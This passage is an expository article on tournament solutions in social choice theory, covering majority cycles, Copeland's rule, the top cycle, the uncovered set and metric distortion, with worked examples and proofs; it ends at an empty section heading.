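# Tournament solutions: choosing when majority preferences cycle

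## What goes wrong when majority preferences cycle?

Tournament solutions are rules for choosing among options that a group has compared two at a time by majority vote. They belong to social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a decision, and they use only information about which option beat which. An option can be anything a group may choose, such as a candidate for office, a bill, a written rule, or one of several responses that an AI system could give. If one option beats all the others, the choice is easy. But there may be no such option. One majority may prefer *a* to *b*, another *b* to *c*, and a third *c* to *a*. Then, whichever option the group picks, most of its members would have preferred another.

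*Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) traces the study of pairwise majorities to Ramon Llull in the thirteenth century and the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth. Condorcet's paradox, from 1785, needs only three voters. The first ranks *a* over *b* over *c*, the second *b* over *c* over *a*, and the third *c* over *a* over *b*. The first and third voters prefer *a* to *b*, the first and second prefer *b* to *c*, and the second and third prefer *c* to *a*. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

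In 1950 the economist Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, used the same three rankings to show that a cycle leaves a community without a consistent ranking of its options. He imagined a community that must choose repeatedly among disarmament, cold war and hot war, where sometimes only two of the three are available. A rational community would rank the three once and each time choose the highest-ranked option available. Majority voting yields no such ranking, because any ranking that puts *a* above *b* and *b* above *c* must also put *a* above *c*, but a majority prefers *c* to *a*. Arrow saw a real example in the bills on school funding then before the US Congress, where the choices were no federal aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

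Legislatures usually reach an outcome anyway, because they vote on pairs in a fixed order and then stop. In Condorcet's example, that order determines the winner, since the option that enters last always wins. If the first vote is between *a* and *b*, the winner then loses to *c*. If it is between *b* and *c*, the winner then loses to *a*.

Majority preferences can cycle even when the majorities in the cycle are large. Suppose eleven voters rank eleven options, and each voter's ranking is the previous voter's with the bottom option moved to the top. Every option then loses to some other option by ten votes to one.

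### Terms, and a larger example

We assume from here on that the number of voters is odd and that each voter ranks all the options without ties. Option *x* **beats** option *y* when a majority of voters prefer *x* to *y*. Under these assumptions, one option in every pair beats the other. A **tournament** is the full record of which option beats which, like the results of a round-robin event, where each player meets every other player once. A **Condorcet winner** is an option that beats every other option. There is at most one, since two would have to beat each other.

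The case for choosing a Condorcet winner, when one exists, is that no rival has majority support against it. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) points out that a majority that agrees on a single rival can overthrow any other choice. In a cycle, every option can be overthrown this way, which leaves the question of what a group may still reasonably choose.

A **tournament solution**, as Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein define it in *Tournament Solutions*, is a rule that takes any tournament and returns a nonempty set of its options, called the **choice set**. The rule must ignore the options' names, so relabeling the options changes only the labels in the choice set. The rule returns a set because requiring a single option is sometimes too demanding, as shown below. The definition is so permissive that it includes the useless rule that always returns every option. The better-known solutions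 also return the Condorcet winner alone whenever there is one.

Three options are too few to show much about how a rule behaves, so this example has five. Three equal blocs, say 101 voters each, rank the options as follows.

| Bloc | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | *e* |
| 2 | *c* | *d* | *a* | *e* | *b* |
| 3 | *e* | *b* | *d* | *a* | *c* |

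The next table shows how many blocs prefer the row option to the column option. A 2 means the row option wins.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | *e* | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | – | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | *b*, *c*, *e* |
| *b* | 1 | – | 2 | 2 | 1 | *c*, *d* |
| *c* | 1 | 1 | – | 2 | 2 | *d*, *e* |
| *d* | 2 | 1 | 1 | – | 2 | *a*, *e* |
| *e* | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | – | *b* |

No row has four wins, so there is no Condorcet winner. Alternatives *a*, *b* and *d* form a cycle, since *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *d* and *d* beats *a*. All five alternatives also form a cycle, since *a* beats *c*, *c* beats *e*, *e* beats *b*, *b* beats *d* and *d* beats *a*. Every win is two blocs to one, so majority size gives no reason to discount one win rather than another.

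### Any pattern of wins can occur

McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that for any number of options and any choice of winner in each pair, some group of voters, each with an ordinary ranking, has exactly those majorities. Five options, for example, make ten pairs and so 1,024 possible patterns of wins. Voters with consistent preferences can produce every one of these patterns, so a tournament solution cannot leave any of them out as impossible.

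The proof constructs two voters for each pair of options. Suppose *x* is to beat *y*, and call the remaining options *z*₁, *z*₂, …, *z*ₖ.

1. The first voter ranks *x* at the top, then *y*, then *z*₁, *z*₂, …, *z*ₖ.
2. The second voter ranks the remaining options first, in reverse order *z*ₖ, …, *z*₂, *z*₁, and then *x*, and then *y* at the very bottom.

Both voters prefer *x* to *y*. They disagree on every other pair, because the first puts *x* and *y* above all the *z*'s, the second puts them below, and the two voters order the *z*'s in opposite ways. Together they add two votes to *x*'s lead over *y* and leave every other contest unchanged. Doing this for every pair puts each intended winner ahead by two votes. With *m* options there are *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, so the construction uses *m*(*m* − 1) voters.

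That number is even, but requiring an odd number of voters doesn't rule out any tournament. Each lead is two votes, and removing any one voter changes each lead by one, so every pairwise winner stays ahead.

For the smallest cycle, the recipe produces the rankings *abc* and *cab* for *a* over *b*, *bca* and *abc* for *b* over *c*, and *cab* and *bca* for *c* over *a*. These six rankings are those of Condorcet's three voters, each appearing twice.

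McGarvey's recipe uses more voters than necessary. It would require twenty voters for the five-option example, which needs only three blocs. Stearns in 1959 and Erdős and Moser in 1964 showed that the number of voters sufficient to produce any tournament on *m* options grows only in proportion to *m*/log *m*.

A very small committee choosing among many options may be unable to produce some patterns that a large public can. Three voters can produce every pattern on up to seven options, but not every pattern on eight. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) shows that five voters can produce every pattern on twelve options, and gives patterns on twenty-two options that they cannot produce. The exact threshold for five voters is still unknown. The theorem establishes what can happen, not how often, but a rule that a group adopts in advance must give an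 answer for every tournament.

### Why look only at wins and losses?

A tournament omits some of the information in voters' rankings, such as the size of each majority and how many people ranked each option first. Discarding this information needs some defence.

Part of the defence is that majority rule is very hard to improve on when there are just two options. May's theorem, from 1952, shows that with an odd number of voters, majority rule is the only rule that always names one winner, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and never makes a winner lose because a voter has switched to it. Suppose another rule met these conditions but elected *x* with fewer votes than *y*. If voters then moved from *y* to *x* until the two totals had traded places, *x* would still have to win, since it had only gained support. But *y* would also have to win, because the options had swapped positions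 and the rule treats them alike, which is a contradiction. Brandt and colleagues add that almost all common voting rules reduce to majority rule when there are only two options, and they conclude that a majority preference between two options seems to express something basic about what the group prefers.

The step from pairs to longer menus relies on a remark of Arrow's. If a rational chooser would take *x* when offered only *x* and *y*, that chooser prefers *x* to *y*. The choices from every pair therefore determine the chooser's whole ranking, and with it the choice from any larger menu.

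A group whose majorities cycle is not a rational chooser in this sense. It has no ranking for its pairwise choices to reveal, so we cannot use Arrow's remark to prove that wins and losses are enough. I think the modest reading that Brandt and colleagues adopt is more defensible. They keep the pairwise majorities as the group's verdicts, accept that "the best option" may not exist, and look for a different notion to replace it.

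Rules whose result depends only on which option beats which are called C1 rules, the standard name Peter Fishburn gave them in 1977. Their drawback is that they treat a one-vote win the same as a unanimous one, whereas rules that use margins can sometimes break a cycle at its weakest majority.

### A three-way cycle must come back whole

With three options, either one beats the other two, and the choice is easy, or the three form a cycle. In a cycle, every tournament solution must select all three.

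Suppose *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*. If we rename *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, these wins become *b* over *c*, *c* over *a* and *a* over *b*, so the tournament is the same as before. A rule that does not depend on names must therefore choose *b* if it chooses *a*, *c* if it chooses *b*, and *a* if it chooses *c*. Since it has to choose something, it chooses all three.

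Looking at the full rankings would not single out a winner in Condorcet's three-voter example. Relabelling *a* as *b*, *b* as *c* and *c* as *a* turns *abc* into *bca*, *bca* into *cab* and *cab* into *abc*, which are the same three ballots cast by different voters. Any rule that treats voters alike and options alike therefore has to return all three options, whatever information it uses. To choose one, a group must favor some voter or some option, or draw lots.

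When majority preferences cycle, a rule can begin to narrow the choice only if there is a fourth option. In the simplest case, three options form a cycle and the fourth loses to all of them. No relabelling that preserves every majority result can swap the loser with another option, so a rule can drop it. Harder cases arise when the fourth option beats at least one of the others.

### Counting wins

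Most people's first idea is to count how many other options each option beats. This number is the option's **Copeland score**, and Copeland's rule chooses whichever options have the highest score. A Condorcet winner beats every other option, so it always comes first. In the five-option example, *a* scores 3, *b*, *c* and *d* score 2 each, and *e* scores 1, so Copeland's rule picks *a* alone.

Yet blocs 2 and 3, two thirds of the voters, prefer *d*, which the rule excluded, to the winner *a*. This alone doesn't disqualify *a*, because every option in the example loses to at least one other, and *a* is the only one that loses just once. The exclusion of *d* is harder to justify, because it rests only on *d* having two wins to *a*'s three, and those totals depend heavily on which other options are available. If *b*, which the rule did not choose, is removed, *a*, *c* and *d* have two wins each,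 and Copeland's rule returns all three.

A four-option tournament that Brandt and colleagues discuss shows the difficulty more plainly. In it, *w* beats *x* and *y*, *x* beats *y* and *z*, *y* beats *z*, and *z* beats *w*. Copeland's rule chooses *w* and *x*, which have two wins each, over *y* and *z*, which have one each. But *x* and *y* both lose to *w* and both beat *z*, so they might be two drafts of the same bill. With only one draft, the tournament is a three-way cycle and *z* has to be in the choice set. Adding the second draft gives *w* another win and gives *x* a win over its near-copy, while *z* gains no wins. Under Copeland's rule, someone can therefore exclude *z* by submitting the same bill twice.

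## What does the top cycle keep, and why is it often too much?

When there is no Condorcet winner, a group can still look for a set of options that each beat every option outside the set. A nonempty set with this property is called **dominant**. Every tournament has at least one dominant set, because the set of all options has no options outside it. The **top cycle** is the smallest dominant set. If there is a Condorcet winner, it forms a dominant set by itself, so it is the only option in the top cycle.

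This definition works only if there is a single smallest dominant set, and Brandt and Lederer (2021), in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*, give a short proof that there is. Suppose two sets *X* and *Y* are both dominant and neither contains the other. Then *X* has a member *x* that is not in *Y*, and *Y* has a member *y* that is not in *X*. But then *x* beats *y* because *X* is dominant, and *y* beats *x* because *Y* is dominant, which is impossible. So one of any two dominant sets must contain the other, and the smallest of them all is the top cycle.

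The top cycle never has exactly two members. If it did, one of them would beat the other and everything outside the top cycle, which would make it a Condorcet winner.

Several people arrived at the top cycle independently. Benjamin Ward described it in 1961. Good (1971), in *A note on condorcet sets*, defined it for political platforms and credited the starting idea to C. J. Goetz, who had proposed using any dominant set. Because a tournament can have several dominant sets, Good required the smallest. His proof that a smallest one always exists repeatedly removes an option that beats none of the others remaining. There may be no such option if the losing options form a cycle of their own, as they do in a six-option figure in the same note. The theorem is still true, because for any two dominant sets, one contains the other.

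The set is also commonly called the **Smith set**, after John H. Smith. His *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate* (1973) is mainly about point systems and runoffs, but he also proposed that a group should rank every member of a dominant set above every outsider. In 1977, Fishburn applied this requirement to the smallest dominant set.

### Paths of wins

An option *x* reaches *y* if *x* beats *y* by majority, or if *x* beats some option, which beats another, and so on until the last one beats *y*. The top cycle is also the set of options that reach every other option.

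No outsider can reach a member of the top cycle, because somewhere along the path an outsider would have to beat a member, and none does. Every member *x*, however, reaches every other option. Suppose there were options that *x* did not reach. Each would beat *x* and every option *x* reaches, since otherwise *x* could reach it in one more step. The unreached options would then form a dominant set that excludes *x*. But every dominant set contains the top cycle, and therefore *x*, which is a contradiction.

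Starting from any member of the top cycle, you can follow a path of wins that visits every option exactly once. In the five-option example, *e* beats only *b*, but *b* beats *d*, *d* beats *a*, and *a* beats *c*, so *e* is in the top cycle even though it loses to three of the other four options.

### Finding the set

Brandt's *Tournament Solutions and their Applications to Multiagent Decision-Making* gives a procedure for computing the top cycle without listing dominant sets or tracing paths.

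1. Start with the options that have the most wins.
2. Add every option that beats at least one option already in the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing to add.

The starting options always belong to the top cycle. If *k* options lie outside it, each member beats all *k* of them, while an outsider can beat at most the other *k* − 1, so every member has more wins than every outsider. Step 2 never adds an outsider, since no outsider beats a member. When the procedure stops, every option in the set beats every option outside it, so the set is dominant. Since the set lies inside the top cycle, which is the smallest dominant set, it must be the whole top cycle.

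Starting from the options with the most wins saves time. Starting from an arbitrary option gives only the smallest dominant set that contains that option, and trying every starting point would take a number of steps proportional to the cube of the number of options. The procedure above takes time proportional to the number of pairwise results, which is about as long as it takes to read them.

In the five-option example, *a* has three wins and no other option has more than two, so the procedure starts with *a* alone. Then *d* joins because it beats *a*. Next, *b* and *c* join because they beat *d*. Finally, *e* joins because it beats *b*. The top cycle therefore contains all five options, so it doesn't narrow the choice.

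### The case for the top cycle

Every option outside the top cycle loses to every option inside it. So whichever member the group adopts, no majority will prefer an excluded option to it. No smaller set has this property, because any smaller set leaves out some option that beats one of its members.

This makes the top cycle a reasonable minimum standard for other voting methods. A method meets the **Smith criterion** if it always chooses from the top cycle. Brandt and Lederer list several that do, including Copeland's rule and three rules that use margins: Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule. Some methods for training AI systems on human preferences also choose only from the top cycle.

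The criterion is weak, but it rules out some serious proposals. The maximin rule, also known as the Simpson–Kramer rule, elects the option whose worst defeat is the narrowest. It always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one. Suppose 21 voters choose among *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*. Seven rank the first three options *pqr*, seven *qrp* and seven *rpq*. Ten of the 21 rank *s* above all three, and the other eleven rank it below them. Then *p* beats *q*, *q* beats *r* and *r* beats *p*, each by 14 votes to 7, and all three beat *s* by 11 to 10. Maximin elects *s*, even though it loses to every other option, because its worst defeat is by only one vote.

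*The Condorcet set*, a paper on majority voting over connected propositions, offers another argument for the top cycle. It considers a ranking of the options only if no other ranking agrees with the majority on all the same pairs and at least one more. The options that come first in at least one of these rankings are exactly the members of the top cycle.

However, "as far as possible" is a loose standard. The ranking *e*, *b*, *d*, *a*, *c* meets it because each alternative beats the next, and any ranking that preserves those four wins must be the same ranking. But it agrees with only five of the ten majorities in the example, while *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e* agrees with eight.

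### What happens when there are ties

With an even number of voters, two options can tie, and the top cycle can then be defined in two ways. The Smith set is still the smallest set whose members all beat every outsider, and a tie does not count as a win. The political theorist Thomas Schwartz studied this set, which he called GETCHA, and a smaller one, which he called GOCHA and others call the **Schwartz set**. The Schwartz set combines every minimal set whose members never lose to an outsider, though they may tie with one. A set is minimal if it contains no smaller set of the same kind.

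The Smith and Schwartz sets can differ with only two voters. If one voter ranks three options *pqr* and the other ranks them *rpq*, both prefer *p* to *q*, and the other two pairs tie. No option beats *p* or *r*, so each is an unbeaten set by itself, and the Schwartz set contains only these two. The Smith set contains all three options because *q* ties with *r* and *r* ties with *p*, so no smaller set beats everything outside it.

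Brandt and colleagues show that the Smith set consists of the options that would be in the top cycle under at least one way of breaking the ties. If *q* won its tie with *r*, and *r* won its tie with *p*, the three options would form a cycle and *q* would be in the top cycle. The Smith set suits cases where a "tie" is really a missing comparison, because it keeps every option that the missing results might put in the top cycle. When no pair ties, the Smith and Schwartz sets are the same.

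The Smith set keeps *q* in this example even though both voters prefer *p*. The same thing can happen without any ties.

### Keeping an option that everyone would reject

Three voters rank four options as follows.

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* | *w* | *y* | *z* |
| 2 | *z* | *x* | *w* | *y* |
| 3 | *y* | *z* | *x* | *w* |

All three prefer *x* to *w*, so *w* is **Pareto-dominated**. But two of the three prefer *w* to *y*, two prefer *y* to *z*, and two prefer *z* to *x*. That gives *w* a path of wins to every other option, so the top cycle contains all four.

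A legislature could end up with *w*. Suppose it votes on the options in the order *x*, *z*, *y*, *w*, and all members vote sincerely, meaning for whichever of the two options on the floor they prefer. Then *z* defeats *x*, *y* defeats *z*, and *w* defeats *y*. The legislature passes *w*, although every member prefers *x*, which they rejected in the first vote.

Given a suitable order, sincere votes of this kind can elect any member of the top cycle, but no other option. To elect a particular member, an agenda-setter can list all the options, starting with that member, so that each beats the next, and then put them to the vote in reverse order. In the five-option example, the order *c*, *a*, *d*, *b*, *e* elects *e*. An option outside the top cycle can never win, because once a member of the top cycle comes up for a vote, only another member can defeat it. The top cycle is therefore the set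 of options that an agenda-setter could get sincere voters to elect, which is a poor reason to regard all of them as acceptable.

The pattern of wins is the same as in the earlier example of a bill submitted twice. Here *x* and *w* correspond to the two drafts, since both lose to *z* and both beat *y*. The top cycle keeps *w* even though everyone prefers *x* to it.

### The principle that brings it in

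A theorem that Georges Bordes published in 1976 helps explain why. It concerns a consistency condition called **β+**, which compares a rule's choices from a full menu of options with its choices from any shorter menu drawn from it. If the shorter menu contains at least one of the rule's choices from the full menu, β+ requires that everything the rule chooses from the shorter menu also be chosen from the full one. Bordes's theorem implies that, among rules that choose the majority winner from every pair, the top cycle is the smallest that satisfies β+.

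Suppose a rule of this kind chooses *y* from the full menu, and some option *x* beats *y*. From the menu of just *x* and *y*, the rule chooses *x*. Because that menu contains *y*, which the rule chose from the full menu, β+ requires the rule to choose *x* from the full menu too. The choice set therefore includes every option that beats one of its members, as in step 2 of the procedure above. This makes it dominant, so it contains the top cycle.

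The top cycle satisfies β+. If the shorter menu includes some members of the full menu's top cycle, those members beat everything else on the shorter menu. They form a dominant set there, so the shorter menu's top cycle must lie inside it.

β+ is appealing partly because of its connection to rational choice. Dong (2021), in *Local Rationalizability and Choice Consistency*, explains that choosing according to a ranking amounts to satisfying two conditions, α and β+. Under α, an option chosen from a menu must still be chosen when other options are removed. Majority cycles make this impossible, because a rule must return all three options from a three-way cycle, and α would then require it to return both options from each pair, including the loser. The top cycle violates α but fully satisfies β+.

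The top cycle may keep more than a group should want. Dong finds α intuitive but calls the usual reasoning for β+ far-fetched, and the four-option example supports that judgment. Once *y* is in the choice set, β+ requires including *w* because *w* beats *y*, even though *x* is also available and everyone prefers it to *w*. Leaving out *y* would not help. The only dominant set in this tournament contains all four options, so every rule that satisfies β+ and follows the majority on pairs must return *w*. The Schwartz set fails β+. In the two-voter example, it returns both *q* and *r* when they are the only options, since they tie, but when *p* is also available it keeps *r* and drops *q*.

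### How much does the defect matter?

Brandt and Lederer consider the defect tolerable. As the number of voters grows, they become less likely to all prefer one option to another. Most real elections that researchers have studied also have a Condorcet winner, in which case the top cycle contains only that option. The argument is good for large elections but weaker for a committee of three or five, where unanimity is much more likely. It also doesn't address the size of the top cycle. In the five-option example, *e* is not Pareto-dominated, since a third of the voters rank it first, and the top cycle still keeps it because of one win.

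In 1979 Bordes considered a direct fix, removing all Pareto-dominated options before finding the top cycle of the rest. In the four-option example, this removes *w* and leaves *x*, *y* and *z*, which form a three-way cycle.

The order of the two steps matters. Suppose there is also an option *v*, which voter 1 ranks first, voter 2 ranks last, and voter 3 ranks between *x* and *w*. Option *v* beats *w* and loses to the other three. If the group removes *w* first, *v* has no wins left and drops out. If the group finds the top cycle first, *v* gets in through its win over *w*, even though everyone would reject *w*. Option *v* then stays after the group removes *w*, because no option is unanimously preferred to it.

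Bordes's repair needs the voters' rankings. A tournament shows that *x* beats *w*, but not whether the vote was unanimous, so the repaired rule is no longer a tournament solution. Wins and losses alone can still justify dropping *w*, however, because *x* beats *w* and everything that *w* beats, just as *a* beats *e* and everything that *e* beats in the five-option example.

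## When can an option be dropped because another beats everything it beats?

One option **covers** another when it beats that option and everything that option beats. The **uncovered set** contains the options that no other option covers. According to Brandt and colleagues, Fishburn in 1977 and the political scientist Nicholas Miller in 1980 independently proposed this set, and the idea goes back to Gillies's 1959 work on game theory.

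In the five-option example, *a* covers *e*, and no other option is covered. Only *d* beats *a*, and *d* loses to *b*, which *a* beats. Both *a* and *e* beat *b*, but both lose to *d*, which *b* beats. Both *a* and *b* beat *c*, but *a* loses to *d* and *b* loses to *e*, both of which *c* beats. Both *b* and *c* beat *d*, but both lose to *a*, which *d* beats. The uncovered set is therefore *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.

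Covering cannot cycle, even though majority preference can. Suppose *x* covers *y* and *y* covers *z*. Then *x* beats everything that *y* beats, which includes *z* and everything that *z* beats, so *x* covers *z*. A cycle would therefore make an option cover itself, which is impossible because no option beats itself. So if we start from a covered option and keep moving to one that covers the current option, we never return to an earlier option and must eventually reach an uncovered one. The uncovered set is therefore never empty, and every option the rule excludes is covered by an uncovered one.

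An option with the most wins is always uncovered, since any option that covered it would have at least one more win. Copeland's rule therefore chooses only from the uncovered set. However, the uncovered set can include options that Copeland's rule unfairly drops, such as *z* in the earlier example of a bill submitted twice. In that example, the uncovered set excludes only *y*, the weaker draft, because *x* covers it.

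### Two steps are enough

Members of the top cycle can reach every other option by a path of wins, however long. Uncovered options are exactly those that can reach every other option in at most two steps.

Suppose *x* is uncovered and *y* beats it. Since *y* does not cover *x*, *x* beats some option *z* that *y* does not beat. Then *z* beats *y*, so *x* reaches *y* through *z*. Conversely, suppose *x* reaches every other option in one or two steps. Then no option *y* can cover *x*, because *x* beats either *y* itself or some *z* that beats *y*.

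The uncovered set therefore always lies inside the top cycle. In the five-option example, *e* reaches *b* in one step, *c* and *d* in two, and *a* only in three, through *b* and *d*.

A computer can check this with matrix multiplication. Let *M* be a table with a 1 wherever the row option beats the column option and a 0 elsewhere. The entries of *M*² count the two-step paths from the row option to the column option. Adding *M* counts the direct wins, and adding the identity matrix *I* puts a 1 on the diagonal, so each option counts as reaching itself. An option is uncovered exactly when its row in *M*² + *M* + *I* contains no zeros. This is the sum for the five-option example.

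| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *b* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| *c* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| *d* | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| *e* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The only zero is in row *e*, under *a*. With fast matrix multiplication, the test takes time proportional to about *m*^2.38 for *m* options, which is somewhat longer than it takes to find the top cycle.

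The two-step principle also makes it easy to explain why an option is in the set. Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2025), in *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports*, looked for the fewest pairwise results that guarantee an option's place whatever the other results are. For the uncovered set, the number is always *m* − 1. In the five-option example, four of the ten results are enough for *c*: it beats *d* and *e*, *d* beats *a*, and *e* beats *b*. Fewer are never enough, because some rival would then have no recorded loss and could become a Condorcet winner by winning its remaining contests.

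### Options that everyone would reject

The uncovered set never contains a Pareto-dominated option. If everyone prefers *x* to *y*, then *x* beats *y*. If *y* beats some option *z*, every voter in that majority prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, and so prefers *x* to *z*. So *x* also beats *z*, and therefore covers *y*.

Covering does this without using the voters' rankings, unlike Bordes's repair of the top cycle. It also avoids the problem with the order of steps. In the example with the added option *v*, *x* covers both *w* and *v*, so both drop out at once.

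The drawback is that covering also removes some options that are not Pareto-dominated. In the five-option example, it removes *e* even though a third of the voters rank *e* first. But these three rankings produce exactly the same wins and losses.

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *b* | *d* | *a* | *c* | *e* |
| 2 | *c* | *d* | *a* | *e* | *b* |
| 3 | *a* | *e* | *b* | *c* | *d* |

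Here all three voters prefer *a* to *e*. A tournament solution gives the same result for these voters as for the original blocs, so it must exclude *e* in both cases or risk choosing an option that every voter ranks below *a*.

Brandt and Geist (2016), in *Finding Strategyproof Social Choice Functions via SAT Solving*, prove that a tournament solution avoids all Pareto-dominated options, whatever the voters' rankings, if and only if it always chooses from the uncovered set. The uncovered set is therefore the largest tournament solution with this guarantee.

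Their proof adapts McGarvey's construction to show that if *x* covers *y*, voters who all prefer *x* to *y* can produce the same tournament.

1. Take each other option *z* in turn. The options *x*, *y* and *z* cannot form a cycle, because that would require *y* to beat *z* and *z* to beat *x*. So majority preference puts the three in a consistent order, with *x* above *y*. Add one voter who ranks them at the top in that order, followed by the rest, and another who ranks the rest first in reverse, followed by the three in the same order.
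2. For each pair of options *u* and *v* other than *x* and *y*, where *u* beats *v*, add one voter who ranks *u*, *v*, *x*, *y* at the top in that order, followed by the rest. Add another who ranks the rest in reverse, then *x*, *y*, *u*, *v*.

The two voters in each pair have opposite preferences on every contest except the ones the pair was added to settle and the one between *x* and *y*. Everyone prefers *x* to *y*, and adding one more voter with that preference makes the total odd without changing any result. The construction may need many voters, so the theorem doesn't rule out a larger set for a committee of fixed size. In the five-option example, though, three voters are enough.

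### A weaker consistency condition

Bordes's theorem characterizes the top cycle using β+. In 1986, Hervé Moulin similarly characterized the uncovered set using a weaker condition called **expansion**, or γ. A rule satisfies expansion if, whenever it chooses the same option from two menus, it also chooses that option from the two menus combined. The uncovered set is the smallest tournament solution that satisfies expansion and chooses the majority winner from every pair.

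The two-step principle makes this easy to prove. If *x* reaches everything on each of two menus in at most two steps, it does so on the combined menu too, so the uncovered set satisfies expansion. Now take any other tournament solution that satisfies expansion and follows the majority on pairs, and let *x* be uncovered. For each option *y* that *x* beats, the solution chooses *x* from the menu of *x* and *y*. For each option *y* that beats *x*, there is some *z* that beats *y* and loses to *x*, so the three form a cycle. Every tournament solution returns all three members of a three-way cycle, so *x* is chosen from that menu too. These small menus together contain every option, so by expansion the solution must choose *x* from the full menu.

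Expansion is easier to defend than β+, because it protects an option only when the rule has already chosen that option from both menus. In the four-option example, β+ brings in *w* because *w* beats *y*. Expansion would bring in *w* only if the rule chose *w* from a smaller menu containing *x*. The uncovered set never does this, since *x* covers *w* on any menu that contains both.

### How costly can an uncovered option be?

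A tournament contains no information about how strongly voters feel, but if their preferences come from distances, the two-step principle still limits how bad an uncovered option can be. Suppose voters and options are points in a space, and each voter prefers nearer options. The space can have any shape, as long as a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. An option's total distance is the sum of its distances from all the voters. The **metric distortion** of a rule is the largest possible ratio between the total distance of an option it chooses and the lowest total distance of any option.

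Suppose *x* beats *y* directly, and let *L* be the distance between them. Any voter who prefers *x* is at least *L*/2 from *y*, since a voter closer than that to *y* would be farther from *x*. More than half the voters prefer *x*, so the average distance to *y* is at least *L*/4. Replacing *y* with *x* doesn't increase the distance for voters who prefer *x*, and it adds at most *L* for each of the others, who are less than half the total. The average therefore rises by at most *L*/2, which is at most twice the average distance to *y*. So the average distance to *x* is at most three times the average distance to *y*.

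Suppose *x* beats *z* and *z* beats *y*. A careful argument gives a bound of five, whereas applying the previous result twice would give nine. Let *L* again be the distance between *x* and *y*, and let *K* be the distance between *z* and *y*.

1. More than half the voters prefer *z* to *y*, and each of them is at least *K*/2 from *y*. If *K* is at least *L*, the average distance to *y* is therefore at least *L*/4.
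2. Suppose *K* is less than *L*. More than half the voters prefer *x* to *z*. If such a voter is at distance *t* from *y*, the voter is at most *t* + *K* from *z*, and so at most *t* + *K* from *x*. The distance from *x* to *y* is then at most 2*t* + *K*, so *t* is at least (*L* − *K*)/2.
3. A voter with both preferences prefers *x* to *y*, and so is at least *L*/2 from *y*, which is the sum of *K*/2 and (*L* − *K*)/2. Each of these two amounts therefore counts for more than half the voters, and the average distance to *y* is again at least *L*/4.

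Replacing *y* with *x* adds at most *L* to anyone's distance, and *L* is at most four times the average distance to *y*. The average distance to *x* is therefore at most five times the average distance to *y*. An uncovered option reaches the option with the lowest average distance in at most two steps, so its own average distance is at most five times the minimum. Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl proved this bound in 2015.

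No tournament solution can guarantee a ratio below five between the voters' total distance to a chosen option and the smallest possible total. In one example, *x*, *y* and *z* lie on a line at −2, 0 and 2, with 500 voters at 0, 500 at 1, and one off the line at distance 2 from all three options. Voters rank equally distant options in the order *x*, *z*, *y*; tiny shifts in position would produce the same preferences without ties. Then *x* beats *z* and *z* beats *y*, each by one vote, and *y* beats *x*. Because the three options form a cycle, every tournament solution must include *x*. The voters' total distance to *x* is 2,502, nearly five times their total distance to *y*, which is 502.

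The top cycle has no fixed bound. For longer paths, the argument above shows that every two steps move the path farther from *y* by at most four times *y*'s average distance. A member that needs four steps to reach the best option can therefore have at most nine times its average distance, one that needs six at most thirteen times, and so on. An example with three equal blocs of voters, each at distance 2 from the others, shows that average distances can grow this way. It has six options at the following distances.

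| Option | Bloc 1 | Bloc 2 | Bloc 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *q* | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.67 |
| *r* | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.33 |
| *s* | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3.67 |
| *t* | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.33 |
| *u* | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5.67 |

Suppose that a bloc equally far from two options prefers the one lower in the table. Tiny adjustments to the distances can again ensure this. Then each option beats the one above it with the support of two blocs, and *p* beats *u* unanimously. All six options are therefore in the top cycle, even though the voters' total distance from *u* is more than five times their total distance from *p*. Continuing the pattern makes this ratio as large as we like. The uncovered set excludes *u*, because *u* beats only *t*, and *p* beats both *u* and *t*.

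### The best bound for a single choice

Copeland's rule, however ties are broken, picks a single uncovered option and so has a distortion of at most five. No other way of picking one option from the tournament improves on that bound, because in a three-way cycle the rule must pick one member, and the voters could be placed so that this member has the largest total distance from them.

Using full rankings can lower the bound to three but no further. Suppose half the voters prefer *x* and half prefer *y*. If the rule picks *x*, its supporters might all be halfway between the two options, while the other voters are at *y*. The voters' total distance from *x* is then three times their total distance from *y*. If the rule picks *y*, the same example works with the names exchanged.

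For several years nobody knew whether any rule achieved three. In 2019, Munagala and Wang lowered the bound to 2 + √5, or about 4.24, using a version of the uncovered set that takes margins into account. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah reached three in 2020. Kizilkaya and Kempe later found plurality veto, a much simpler rule with the same guarantee. Each option starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first, and options with no points drop out. The voters then take turns removing a point from the remaining option they like least, and the last option left wins.

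If a group wants the lowest worst-case total distance between its members and the chosen option, these results are a reason to collect rankings and use a rule like plurality veto. The guarantee assumes that distances explain people's preferences. It also concerns only the total distance, so a choice that meets it can still be very bad for a minority.

### Parties and policy spaces

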